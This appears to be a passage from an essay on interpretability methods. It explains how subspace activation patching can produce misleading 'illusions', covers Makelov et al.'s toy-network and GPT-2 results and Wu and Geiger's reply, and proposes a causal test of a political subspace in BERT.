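| Probability of any noun in the subject's place | .85 | .85 | .82 |
| Probability of any verb in the verb's place | .54 | .50 | .52 |

Removing less than 1% of the dimensions therefore had a specific effect, and each subspace served as a control for the other. When Hernandez and Andreas used iterative nullspace projection instead, the effects were larger but less controlled. The experiment is good evidence that BERT's final step uses these subspaces, but it does not test whether earlier layers do.

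### How patching can mislead

Removal shows what happens without some information. Subspace patching tests whether different information changes the output in the expected way. To patch from input A into input B along a direction v of length 1, with activations a and b, one computes

patched activation = b + (v · a − v · b)v.

Makelov and colleagues showed that this can succeed even when the model does not normally use the direction. Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

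y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third passes the input on. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 gives these results:

| Direction patched | Hidden units after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
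| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units combined | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The combined direction is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two inputs differ along this direction only because of the first unit, but the patch spreads that difference over both units. This activates the second unit, which no real input does, and the output becomes 5. A researcher might conclude that the network stores its input along this direction, although neither unit normally contributes to the output.

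Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on a task that Huang and Hahn later used, completing the sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names, then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They did this in the hidden activation of an MLP, a small network inside each layer, which earlier work had found to matter little for this task. They also did it in the residual stream, the running total of all earlier layers' outputs.

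A matrix turns the 3,072 numbers in the MLP's hidden activation into 768, so at least 2,304 of the activation's dimensions have no effect on the output. Any direction in the activation space splits into a connected part, which the matrix passes on, and a disconnected part, which it discards. In the table, a fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers the right name on average.

| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Wrong name predicted |
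|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation did not help, but patching one direction within it had a sizeable effect. Most of this effect depended on the direction's disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect when they patched only its connected part. They conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and that the model really uses the residual-stream direction.

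### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) made three objections. The first is that good directions also fail the test. In the toy network, the third unit is the direction (0, 0, 1), and its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The test would therefore count the third unit as an illusion, even though it is the one unit that passes on the input.

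This calculation depends on using the connected part at its reduced length, but the patching formula assumes a direction of length 1. After rescaling to that length, the same patch gives exactly 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but here it removes the effect. Even with rescaling, the test doesn't work in this network, because the combined direction has a connected part that points the same way, so it passes too. With only one output number, the connected parts of all directions differ only in length, so the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones. In GPT-2 the connected part can point in up to 768 independent directions, so the test can be informative there.

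Their second objection is to the word "illusion". Real activations vary in directions that later steps ignore, so a direction that faithfully describes this variation will usually have a disconnected part. They regard the results as facts about how networks distribute information across units. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the roles in the toy network are somewhat artificial, because rotating its hidden units makes the combined direction take the role of the third unit. But they argued that such a rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix different components. They also thought it implausible that almost every MLP between two communicating components would contain two genuine signals that happen to cancel out.

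The third objection concerns the strength of the evidence. The MLP direction made GPT-2 predict the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the method failed to find any relevant structure, and they report a figure of about 85% for a direction in one of their own studies. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the model's preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

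Members of the two groups worked together despite the dispute. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites a version of the illusion paper that lists Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as a co-author. Méloux and colleagues later treated the phenomenon as a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways could each produce the same behaviour. In their example, a network copies its input to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone explains the output, so removing units cannot show which explanation is right. Setting each unit to 1 separately shows that the output depends on both.

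The GPT-2 results support caution in interpreting a successful patch, which shows that a direction can control the output but not that the model normally uses it. For more evidence, the researcher should compare the patch with one of the whole component, and repeat it with only the connected part of the direction, rescaled to length 1. It also helps to check whether activations from real inputs vary along the connected part and whether the patched activation resembles any of them. Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream less likely to be misleading in this way than patches inside an MLP.

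### What a negative result means for an indexical reading

Hofmann and colleagues did not test whether the ideological subspace affects BERT's output. One could test this by masking "immigrants" or a nearby word in Reddit sentences, then patching the subspace with its average value from left-wing or right-wing forums. If BERT uses the subspace, the probabilities of politically loaded words at the masked position should shift in the expected direction, and by more than they do after changes of the same size to random subspaces.

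Changing the embedding of "immigrants" in BERT's last layer can affect only the prediction at that position. To influence the prediction for a neighbouring word, the researcher has to patch an earlier layer. The ideological subspace may span different directions in that layer, so the researcher would need to search for it again there.

A negative result would not refute the indexical reading. The embeddings can reveal which forum a text came from even if BERT never uses this information to predict a word, just as tree rings record dry years whether or not the tree uses the record. The indexical claim is that the layout of the subspace reflects the political camps, and tests on new forums are the right evidence for it. The model may also use the subspace despite a negative result, because a backup pathway could hide the effect of removing it.

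A positive result would not confirm that the subspace is "ideological" either, because patching a subspace that encoded hostility could also make BERT predict "criminals" more often. But the claim that the subspace makes BERT's predictions politically biased does need a causal test, because it is about what the model does.
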